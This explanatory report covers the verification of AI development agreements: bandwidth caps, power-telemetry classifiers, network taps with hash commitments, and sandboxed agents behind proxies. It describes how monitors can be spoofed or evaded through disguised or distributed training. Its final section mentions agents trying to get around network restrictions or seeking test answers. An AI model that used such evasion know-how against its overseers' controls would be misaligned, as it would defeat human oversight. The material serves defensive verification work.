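The gradients take up about as much space as the model, and a step may last only seconds. Each group therefore sends and receives the equivalent of a whole model every few seconds throughout the run. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, says this is why developers like to keep all the machines in one building.

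During inference, users' text and the model's answers travel as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words that take up about two bytes each. Each copy of the model answers independently of the others, so a verifier could drastically slow the links between groups and users would hardly notice.

An observer outside a site cannot see this difference between training and inference traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that gradients travel over the site's internal network, while its external traffic is modest and intermittent even during training.

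### An estimate for a 671-billion-parameter model

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the gap for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, or weights. If each gradient takes two bytes, one full set is

671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes

Each group both sends and receives a set in every step. With a step of ten seconds, the traffic is

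2 × 1.34 × 10¹² ÷ 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

Sarbakysh and Moskvin round this down to 10¹¹, or 100 GB/s. For inference they assume a group of 72 chips, each handling at most about 10,000 tokens per second:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

They round this to 10⁶, or 1 MB/s, so training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic as inference. The ten-second step is a rough guess, but even with a one-minute step, training would need more than 10,000 times as much.

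Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed using this gap earlier, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They made a similar calculation for the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights and estimated 131 GB/s in each direction for training and 85 kB/s for inference, a gap of about 1.5 million times. They then assumed that training methods that need less communication could bring the first figure down to 13 MB/s, which shrinks the gap to about 150 times. They suggested a cap of one megabit per second (125 kB/s), which would slow even that kind of training about a hundredfold but is only about one and a half times what inference needs. They offered the cap as an illustration and said that setting a real limit would require detailed talks with developers.

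### The July 2026 test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by Scher, built a working version. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. The link between the servers can carry 12.5 GB/s. A small program on each server counted the bytes crossing the link and reported every 15 seconds. Most of the published rates are five-minute averages.

For training, they fine-tuned two language models across both servers: a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a small Mixtral, a "mixture-of-experts" model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. For inference, they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answer text prompts, Stable Diffusion XL draw images from captions, and a third model make five-second videos. They also tried a form of training designed to need little communication.

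| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training, first comparison | about 1 GB/s on average |
| Training, later runs | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Text inference, first comparison | about 10 kB/s on average |
| Image generation | peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | below 1 MB/s, with long pauses between bursts |
| Low-communication training | mostly none, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s |

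The first comparison shows the same 100,000-fold gap as the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The match is partly a coincidence, because the test used much smaller models and far fewer chips.

From these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s between servers. This limit separated training from inference in every test, but image generation came close to it while producing only one image every two seconds. A busier image service could exceed the limit without breaking any rule. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1, 1.4 MB/s, is also above the limit. Compressing the tokens would probably bring that traffic below it, since Scher and Thiergart think each token could shrink to less than one bit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their thresholds are specific to their models and cluster, and they recommend adjusting the limit to the kind and amount of work at each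 site.

Loading a model also breaks the limit. A server needs the weights on its chips before it can answer anything, and copying them at 1 MB/s would take more than 15 days for a 671-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight. Under Scher and Thiergart's stricter cap, loading the largest Llama would take about 75 days. The verifier could allow rare bursts, or limit total traffic over a longer period. A safer option is to send the weights through a server the verifier trusts, which would confirm that the model is permitted before passing it on. Loading is also fairly easy to recognise, because the data flow in only one direction.

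Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that interconnect limits are promising, straightforward to implement, and able to withstand basic attempts to get around them. They also list several "major downsides". The most serious one in their prototype is that the monitoring program was "trivially spoofable", because it ran on the operator's own machines and the operator could have made it report anything. It also watched only the main network link and the connections inside each server, so it would have missed traffic elsewhere. They present the prototype as a starting point, and it shows that the measurement works when the operator is honest.

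### Alerts and hard caps

A verifier could use the 1 MB/s figure in two ways. An *alert* leaves the network at full speed and notifies the verifier when traffic passes the threshold. A *hard cap* slows the network so that traffic can't pass the threshold.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin think alerts would take a few weeks of engineering work to install. Alerts hardly disturb an honest operator, since a false alarm leads only to a question. Their system raised an alert if the rate exceeded 1 MB/s or if more than 2 GB crossed the link in an hour. The hourly total is more reliable, because real exchanges can last milliseconds and a reading every 15 seconds may miss them. But an alert is useful only if the readings are genuine and somebody acts on it, and the training continues until they do.

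A hard cap on bandwidth works regardless of how often anyone measures the traffic. At 1 MB/s, sending one set of gradients for a 671-billion-parameter model would take more than 15 days, whereas a whole training step normally takes ten seconds. An inspector can also physically examine a slow link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that a group called Amodo has prototyped such limits on separate network processors. Scher and Thiergart would also put each group of chips in an enclosure that blocks radio signals, so that nobody can add a hidden wireless link.

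A hard cap burdens honest operators more because, if the limit is too low, legitimate inference slows down or fails and every new model needs an exception. Scher and Thiergart suggest modular networking equipment that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. This equipment would be easy to change if the rules changed, but for the same reason, a state that left the agreement could quickly restore its full training capacity.

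A cap on traffic between groups also does not prevent training inside one group. Scher and Thiergart chose groups of 128 H100s, large enough to run the biggest Llama efficiently. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, so training Grok 4 on them would take about 300 years, but training a much smaller model would be feasible. The cap therefore suits an agreement about frontier models better than one about, for example, small models trained on dangerous biological data.

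Both versions reveal little about the operator's business, because they measure only the amount of data and work just as well on encrypted data. Network taps that record the content would reveal much more.

### Work that is partly training and partly inference

The hundred-thousandfold gap applies to *pre-training*, in which a developer adjusts all of a model's weights using a huge body of data. Other ways of improving a model need less traffic. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, and it takes most of the computation. The adjustments still create gradient traffic, but they are a much smaller part of the work.

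Traffic at a site where a model is steadily improving may therefore look much like ordinary inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a cap on traffic would prevent reinforcement learning, and whether a developer could gain significant capabilities that way. They raise the same doubt about *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which trains only a small number of weights. If these methods produce large gains, an agreement that relies on traffic limits would stop developers from pre-training new models but not from improving existing ones.

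The amount of traffic also can't show whether a model's answers go to paying customers or into the next round of reinforcement learning, or whether the model running is permitted or forbidden. AI companies use a good deal of their chip time for experiments, which may not look like either a large training run or a public service.

### Training with little communication

The other threat to the method is *low-communication* or *distributed* training, a way of pre-training in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a while and shares its changes only occasionally. Researchers developed it so that chips in different places could work on one model over ordinary connections.

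In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, one such method cut the total traffic between the two servers from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. It still triggered the alert, because each exchange was a burst at least 150 times the threshold. They conclude that present methods can still be distinguished from inference but that better ones might stay under the threshold. They tested only a basic version, which they describe as a naive attempt, so the result is weak evidence of what a government laboratory could do.

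Low-communication training also weakens monitoring because a large run no longer needs one large site. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across several continents. The largest is about one sixty-seventh the size of DeepSeek-R1. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds it unclear how far these methods can keep up with conventional training at the frontier, and Parshall says nobody knows exactly how much extra computation they need at that scale.

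*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade. It also cites an objection from a critic, Mueller, who regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and thinks that governing it would require control over all such computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. This goes too far for now, since frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips, wherever they are located, but it does show why a verifier can't rely on large buildings and heavy traffic alone to detect training.

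How companies train today may be a poor guide to what would happen under a ban. A company free to train openly has good reason to use one fast cluster. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that breaks an agreement to accept a slower method if it is easier to hide. They think verifiers may therefore have to watch fairly small data centres too, and give 5,000 chips as an example of how many could contribute to a distributed run.

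A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, addresses the problem by defining which chips count as one cluster. As Parshall describes it, chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, are networked to run work together, or are connected by links that carry more than 25 gigabits per second. That threshold is about 3,000 times the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. It helps officials decide which chips to count together, but it is far too high to separate training from inference, and Parshall thinks it would hardly hinder distributed training.

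*Distributed and Decentralised Training* recommends combining customer checks, workload monitoring and on-chip mechanisms to find a training run split among several providers. It adds that this work is still preliminary.

### Recognising training from power and other readings

Training also leaves traces in the chips' energy use. It includes the same pass through the model that produces an answer in inference, but it also calculates gradients, which takes about twice as much computation as that pass. Training on a token therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference. During training, power use also rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange data. Researchers have built classifiers that look for such patterns in *telemetry*, the readings equipment reports about its own state, or in measurements taken from outside the equipment.

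The simplest source of data is the chip itself. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models, and their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. They then went through five rounds of disguising training and improving the classifier in response. Its accuracy averaged about 92% against kinds of disguise it had not been trained on. In the hardest cases, where the evader could study how an earlier version of the classifier worked, accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

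All of these figures assume the readings are true. An operator who controls the software could report false ones, and Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs hardware that prevents this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks in a chip's timing and memory behaviour for signs of use that would not require trusted firmware or counters from the manufacturer.

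A verifier can avoid the problem by using its own measuring instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models absent from the classifier's training data. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which reduced its speed by 28–69%. An improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule. But someone has to install and guard a probe on every chip.

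It may be easier to check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared than whether it is training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded permitted work on an H200 and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different, without needing examples of cheating. The monitor found all 188 scored periods of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

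An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, so an undeclared weather simulation would also trigger one. The method also depends on good reference recordings. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is making them, the monitor may later classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson therefore wants the verifier to supervise the recordings and to test the monitor regularly with known training that closely resembles what an operator might hide.

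Measuring a whole building's power use would take far less work than fitting thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a simulated test of a method that looks for the rhythm of training, roughly one cycle per second, in readings from a facility's power meter. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most successful disguise escaped a full day of monitoring in 13% of runs. In a small training experiment, that disguise also required 93% more computation for the same result.

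Other sources can produce a similar rhythm, such as a chip's own power management and some kinds of batch inference. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth the rhythm away. A data centre may have batteries because steady demand is easier for the electricity grid to handle, so their presence doesn't prove that it is trying to hide training. The verifier can avoid the smoothing by putting the meter between the batteries and the chips.

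Power readings are better at showing what kind of work is running than how much. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on A100 chips showing that, in the worst case, a power meter alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a number format in which the chip runs faster. If the verifier can re-run the declared work under known conditions, the figure drops to about 6% at best, which is still the capacity of about 600 chips at a site with 10,000.

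### From four chips to a large cluster

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's models fit on one or two chips, so their inference needed almost no traffic between servers. Companies often spread one copy of a large model over many servers, which then exchange heavy traffic over the same network that a verifier would want to limit. *DualPath* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that reserves about 99% of its network's bandwidth for traffic among the chips running the model. It uses the rest to move the *KV-cache*, intermediate results stored so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not include such caching in their tests.

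Processing long documents and running agents can increase the need for fast links between sites, according to *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026). The verifier could draw the boundary around a larger group of servers. But a larger group could also train a larger model without sending traffic across the boundary, so the limit would prevent fewer training runs.

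Measurements are also harder to interpret on a shared network. On SAKURAONE, a working cluster for developing language models, the network switches counted all jobs' traffic together, so the totals could not be attributed to individual jobs (*SAKURAONE*, 2026). Readings every 60 seconds also smoothed out the short bursts typical of training. A verifier would need separate counters for each group of chips, and probably more frequent readings.

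False alarms that are rare on one chip would be frequent at a large site. Kimpson's test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. One false alarm is too little evidence for a precise rate, but it shows that a verifier would have to combine readings from many chips before sending anyone to investigate.

Combining power readings from many chips may make large training runs easier to detect. The power use of chips training one model together rises and falls at the same moment, so their shared signal grows in proportion to their number, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out. With 10,000 chips, the shared signal would be 10,000 times as strong as on one chip, but the unrelated fluctuations would be only about 100 times as strong. Rahman and Tajdari also found training on several chips easier to recognise than training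 on one. They detected at least 99.6% of their disguised multi-chip runs, though they tested no more than eight chips at a time.

Nobody has yet published a test of these methods on a cluster of thousands of chips whose operator is trying to cheat. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's first recommendation is a smaller test that repeats their experiment on newer chips with the fast connections that real data centres use. They consider this test cheap and easy to do.

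## Recording the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre

Traffic volumes and power readings can suggest what kind of work a site is doing, but they don't show which model is running or what people use it for. The content of the traffic entering and leaving the site can show this, because it includes users' questions and the model's answers. An operator won't simply give a rival state a copy, since the traffic contains customers' conversations and company secrets. Researchers therefore want to record it in a form that the verifier can check later but can't read.

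### Recording first and checking later

The record would consist of hash commitments, typically 256 bits each. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different hash. There is no practical way to calculate the original data from the hash.

Monitoring at the boundary would work in four stages:

1. Network taps copy everything that passes through the cables between the site and the outside world, and a processor computes hashes of it.
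2. The verifier receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds those data into a sealed facility, where computers check that they match the hashes and that the declared work explains them.

The operator hands over the hashes before it knows which records the verifier will choose, so it can't rewrite damaging records afterwards. The verifier can then learn a lot about the whole record from a fairly small random sample, by the same arithmetic as for a sample of servers. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* adds that the verifier can re-examine old records with newer software. An operator who wanted to cheat would have to guess what that software might find.

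Baker and colleagues count network taps as one of their six layers of verification. The main advantage of taps is that some versions could be fitted to existing data centres, regardless of how secure the chips inside are.

### One request, from arrival to challenge

In April 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a design for the recording stage. They call the device a Secure Gateway Device and place it just behind the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic. Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question:

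1. The site decrypts the question and passes it to the gateway.
2. The gateway hashes the question and forwards it to the chips that run the model.
3. The model produces its answer one token at a time. In the common "streaming" format, each token travels back in its own small message, with about 200 bytes of packaging around it.
4. On the way out, the gateway hashes the messages in groups, for example 150 at a time, and sends the verifier one hash per group. Both sides note when it arrives.
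5. The operator stores the question and the answer, and records which part of which answer went into which hash.

An operator might hide signals in technical details of the traffic, so the gateway also overwrites details that the recipient doesn't need and releases messages on a fixed schedule. Some of the replacement values have to be random, and both sides contribute to those so that neither can choose them.

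In Cankaya and colleagues' example, one user's answer has 120 tokens and another's has 70. The first hash covers all 120 tokens of the first answer and the first 30 of the second. The next hash covers the remaining 40 and whatever follows. If the verifier later challenges the first hash, the operator looks it up and supplies both questions and both answers. The sealed facility then rebuilds the 150 messages and hashes them. If the new hash equals the old one, the operator has supplied the true record.

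The size of the groups is a compromise between the space needed to store the hashes and the computation needed to check them. Hashing every message separately lets the verifier check a tiny piece of work at a time, but creates an enormous number of hashes. A single hash for a whole month would take up almost no space, but the verifier would have to repeat a month of computation to check it.

Very small groups would also endanger privacy. A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier who received a separate hash for every token could hash the whole vocabulary and match each hash to its token. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 messages together.

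### How each side watches the other's device

A verifier has no reason to trust a gateway that the operator built, and the operator won't let a foreign device read its customers' data and transmit without restriction. A chip that both sides trust would solve the problem. But according to Cankaya's overview, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

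The gateway uses *passive optical splitters*. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one passes into the other. Both fibres then carry the same data. A splitter contains no electronics or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter on the processor's outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. Since the operator has the original data, it can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else was sent. The hashes then pass through the operator's own device, which retransmits them so that only the hashes reach the verifier. Another splitter after that device lets the verifier's processor confirm that the operator did not change the hashes.

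Each side therefore has to trust only its own processors and the splitters, which are pieces of glass that both sides can inspect. The splitters reveal a discrepancy but don't show who caused it, so the two sides would still need an agreed way to settle disputes.

### Repeating the work in a sealed facility

The gateway's designers leave the later check to others. A matching hash shows that the operator kept the true record of an answer, but not that the declared model produced it. Cankaya's overview, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds a way to check this by repeating the computation.

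The operator first writes a *manifest*, a list of claims about what the hashes cover. For example, the operator might claim that one run of hashes covers the answer to a certain request and that the next covers a file download. When the verifier challenges some hashes, the operator supplies the data, the relevant entries in the manifest, and the technical details needed to repeat the work. The check takes place on isolated computers inside the operator's building, so the confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

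The overview recommends at least three small clusters with different hardware and software. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster reassembles the messages, checks them against the hashes and the manifest, and runs the declared model on the recorded question. It then checks that the work follows the agreed rules, for example that the model is on an approved list. The clusters compare their verdicts, and no result leaves the facility unless they agree.

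The verifier receives very little information and does not read customers' questions. If everything is in order, it may receive only the list of hashes that passed. If something is wrong, the result can identify the suspicious data by its hashes.

Repeating AI work at a reasonable speed takes powerful AI chips, which neither side can fully vet. The overview proposes giving those chips the input but not the output that the operator declared. A small, simple processor then compares the chips' output with the declared one. A rigged chip can't fake a match without knowing the declared output, so it has to do the computation.

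What a failed check means depends on which step failed. If data are missing or don't match their hash, the operator has failed the challenge. If the repeated run gives a different answer, the operator may have misreported the work, but a technical fault could also cause the difference. If the clusters disagree with one another, the problem may lie in the facility itself.

Zero-knowledge proofs could one day make the sealed facility unnecessary. They are slow, but a verifier who checks only a sample of requests needs few of them. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that the operator of a 200,000-chip fleet had misreported less than 0.028% of that day's requests. Proofs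 for larger models would take more computation, and present systems don't reproduce the exact rounding that AI chips perform.

### What a clean result would prove

If every sampled record matches its hash and every repeated run gives the recorded answer, the verifier can conclude that nearly all the recorded traffic was what the operator declared, and that the declared model produced the answers. This is strong evidence that the operator's declarations are accurate (subgoal 1A).

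Recording the traffic doesn't prove that the chips did only the declared work, because a tap at the boundary is meant only to stop results from leaving unseen. Suppose a site can produce 200 million tokens per second and the records account for 120 million. The other 40% of its capacity may have been idle, or may have been used to train a model that is still inside the building. The tap has nothing to record as long as the results stay inside. If the operator later sends the model out through a tapped cable, the record will contain a large amount of data that no declared work explains. If the operator secretly uses it to answer customers, rerunning the declared model will give answers that differ from the recorded ones.

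Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would also be evidence against hidden work, because a cluster busy with verified work has no capacity left for anything else. This holds for a site that is almost fully used, provided the verifier has a reliable figure for its capacity. The argument is much weaker for a site that is often half idle.

Cankaya's overview therefore suggests an optional second source of evidence, the *memory challenge*. The verifier requests randomly chosen parts of the data a machine should be holding and times the reply. If the verifier has filled the whole memory with known random data, correct and prompt replies show there was no room for anything else. Running the challenge on the working memory of a group of servers would interrupt service for tens of minutes, and including their drives would take hours. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm,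 has run only early experiments with the method.

Taps on the cables between chips would give more direct evidence, but nobody can yet show from the data exchanged between chips that a cluster ran only the claimed work. Baker and colleagues list this analysis as an open problem and expect that operators will probably be able to get around taps and similar devices until research makes substantial progress.

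### Getting exactly the same answer twice

Running the same model on the same question can produce slightly different numbers, because computers round and the order in which they add numbers affects the result. If a chip keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. A verifier who accepts approximate matches can't tell a rounding difference from a small deliberate change.

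Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether these differences are random, using rented Nvidia GPUs and two widely used inference programs with their normal settings. Repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type, as long as the chip type, the software, the number format and the way of splitting the model across chips stayed the same.

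The *batch size*, the number of requests that the chips process together, is the only condition that keeps changing during normal service. It can affect the result, so the operator has to record this extra number for each pass through the model. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference.

The exception was a routine for some models with compressed weights, in which different parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. That order varies from run to run, so recording the settings cannot make the result repeatable. The same model gave repeatable results with a different routine, and Cankaya says that such unpredictable routines have become rare. An agreement could probably exclude them with little downside.

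The verifier may not need the same chips as the data centre. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how four types of Nvidia GPU round numbers. In tests, it correctly predicted every bit of the GPUs' results. Most tests covered separate parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, and one covered a complete pass through it. The program is a proof of concept, not optimised for speed, and imitating a frontier model this way could be very slow. The tests covered only inference, so they don't show that a verifier could repeat a training run exactly.

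Developers could instead write software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Cankaya notes that an early version by Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal losses with its V4 model.

A laboratory result is still some way from a working system. *Fides*, an open-source software simulation of these checks, cites a status report in which Amodo graded work on both a reproducible inference system and reproducible network traffic as "not started". Reproducible traffic matters because network software may divide the same answer into packets differently each time, which changes the hashes. The operator can avoid this by storing the packets exactly as sent or by using software that always divides an answer the same way.

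### Storage, encryption and guards

Cankaya and colleagues estimated how much data an operator would have to keep for a year if 100,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens per second without a break:

200 million tokens per second × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes

The recorded traffic would fill 1,260 petabytes. Storing it on 28-terabyte drives at €500 each would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because it gives every token its own packaging and assumes no compression. The verifier would need a further 200 petabytes to store one hash per token, but only about 1.3 petabytes to store one hash for every 150 messages. Storage may be a smaller obstacle than privacy law, which varies from country to country and may not allow the operator to keep its customers' conversations for so long. The archive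 would also attract thieves.

Chips exchange too much traffic to store in full. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calculates that the links leading out of a single group of 256 chips can carry about 200 terabits per second during training. Taps on these links could record only random samples.

If the operator holds the encryption keys, it can store them with the recorded traffic and give them to the sealed facility after the sessions end, so that the facility can decrypt the record. With confidential computing, the keys may never leave the protected hardware, so even the operator can't decrypt the record. An agreement could require traffic on the tapped cables to be unencrypted. It could instead move the checks into the protected hardware, but then both sides would have to trust the chipmaker.

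Cankaya's overview assumes constant monitoring of the perimeter, the taps' cabling, and everyone who enters or leaves, to make sure that no data leaves over an untapped cable. Sensors would detect suspicious radio and acoustic signals, and inspectors would examine the optical parts at random.

The sealed facility needs stricter protection than the rest of the site, because computers chosen by the verifier handle model weights and customer data there. It might fill only three racks, which would make it easier to protect. The overview leaves open how to protect the line that carries hashes and results to the verifier, and how to power the devices safely.

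### What engineers have built

Many of the parts are ordinary products. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, uses 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. This shows that complete recording works at high speed, although the exchange is recording its own network and doesn't have to satisfy a hostile government.

The gateway and the sealed facility with its three clusters are still only designs. The gateway's designers call their proposal "conceptual for now", and their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts that cost less than the team's time.

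Amodo Design has built and measured one component. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* reports an attempt to hash all the traffic arriving at a 32-core server over a link of 400 gigabits per second. The faster methods kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but no method kept up with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes. The encryption hardware on a specialised network card, which was also tested, reached only 162 gigabits per second.

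The faster methods use a secret key, which makes them poorly suited to a design where the operator must recompute every hash. BLAKE3, the only keyless method tested, kept up only when packets were very large (9,000 bytes). Amodo considers one server per link impractical for a site with more than 10,000 links. It expects some schemes to need specialised chips and plans to test a version on a reprogrammable chip (FPGA).

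Speed is less of a problem at the data centre's boundary. Cankaya's research note estimates that 256 chips running a chatbot send out less than one gigabit per second, so a site with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. The estimate counts only the chatbot's answers, and Cankaya had no data on what else crosses the boundary of a real AI data centre.

Two larger tests are under way. Amodo Design says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published after July 2026, that it is creating a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200s. Its statistical comparison tolerates small numerical differences, so the pilot doesn't depend on exact replay. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team has the final say over the test plan and publishes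 the failures as well as the successes.

### What it might cost

Cankaya's research note estimates the cost of the taps as a share of the whole data centre's cost:

| Where the taps sit | Estimated cost of parts |
|---|---|
| Boundary of the site | about 0.01% |
| Links to storage | about 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between chips | about 0.2–1.5% |

Recording the traffic that crosses the boundary of a site with 200,000 AI chips would take about 150 reprogrammable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. xAI's Colossus 1, a site of this size, cost about $9.3 billion. The estimate assumes 100 times as much traffic as a chatbot service would produce, and it leaves out guards and other physical security.

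The target in Cankaya's overview is for the complete system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If hardware makes up two-thirds of the cost of a site like Colossus 1, as the research note assumes, 1% of the hardware cost is about $62 million. The boundary taps would use little of that budget, but the drives alone for a year's archive would cost about €45 million under the pessimistic estimate for 200,000 chips. Meeting the 1% target would therefore depend on storing the data more efficiently and keeping down the cost of guards.

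Tapping the links between chips is difficult in ways that more money can't quickly fix. Chips in the same rack often communicate over copper, which an optical splitter can't tap. Cankaya expects copper taps to need the manufacturers' cooperation and at least a year of preparation before production could start. Racks are also growing, so more of the traffic will stay on copper.

Tapping even the optical links would strain the supply of parts. The proposed sampling system needs one optical switch for every 256 chips, or about 58,600 switches for the equivalent of 15 million H100s. The industry made roughly 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya would therefore start with taps at the data centre's boundary, add the storage links within about a year, and extend the taps to the links between chips over several years.

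## Watching what an AI system connects to

A tap at the edge of a data centre would let a rival state check an operator's traffic. The operator also has the more routine task of tracking what its own AI systems connect to while they work.

### How an agent gets online

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program, often called a *harness*, that reads this text and carries out the requests in it. If the model requests a web page, the harness fetches the page and adds its contents to the text the model reads next. Each function the harness provides to the model, such as fetching a page, is a *tool*.

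A developer can have the harness check each request before carrying it out. This works well for a tool that does only one thing, such as fetching a page, but less well for a tool that runs code, because a program written by the agent can open its own connections. Developers therefore also put controls in the surrounding network that apply to anything the agent runs.

Suppose a company uses an agent to fix a bug in its software. It runs the agent in a *sandbox*, a temporary computing environment separated from its other machines. The agent needs to download software packages, so the company makes one package store the only permitted destination. All connections pass through a *proxy*, a server that forwards requests to the store and blocks all others. The company also gives the agent a *credential*, such as a digital key, that lets it read the faulty program but not publish a new version or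 open the customer database. The proxy and the package store log each request.

The log should also include refused requests. If an agent keeps trying forbidden addresses, a person should investigate, because the agent may be trying to get around its network restrictions or may need an address that somebody forgot to permit.

### What a log shows

A typical log entry records the time, the sandbox or credential used to make the request, the destination, and the amount of data sent in each direction. It might show that at 14:03 sandbox 212 connected to the package store, sent 3 kilobytes and received 40 megabytes.

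Encryption usually hides the content, but a company can set up the proxy to decrypt the traffic, record it and encrypt it again. The log is then much more informative but also more dangerous to keep, because it contains passwords and customers' data.

Even a complete log does not show why an agent made a connection. AI developers have many legitimate reasons to download data from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent fetching a public dataset for its task can produce the same log entry as one looking for the answers to its test.

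A list of permitted destinations doesn't prevent harm done through those destinations. An agent with a valid credential for a company's ordering system can place a ruinous order, and the log will show an authorised connection of normal size. Many websites accept data as well as supply it, so permission to read a site may also let an agent post to it. Restricting the agent's credential is often a better way to limit this, since a credential can allow reading and forbid writing.

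If many agents share one credential, a log that records only the credential can't show which agent made a request. A log is also useful only if the agent can't change it, so it should be kept on a separate system.

The volume of connections is another problem. If 20,000 agents each open 200 connections an hour, the log grows by 4 million entries an hour. Software that flags one entry in 10,000 as suspicious would still give the staff 400 alerts an hour to read.

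### Slowing down the theft of weights

One network control relies on AI models being large. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, with more than 100 security controls. Most were familiar from other companies, but Anthropic singled out its *egress bandwidth controls* as more specific to AI. They limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model's weights. If an unusual amount of data is leaving, security systems can block the traffic.

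A frontier model's weights can take up about a terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. At a limit of 1 MB/s, copying them out takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Over an ordinary connection of 10 gigabits per second, the same copy takes about 13 minutes. Theft is still possible under the limit, but defenders have days instead of minutes to notice it, provided someone is watching.

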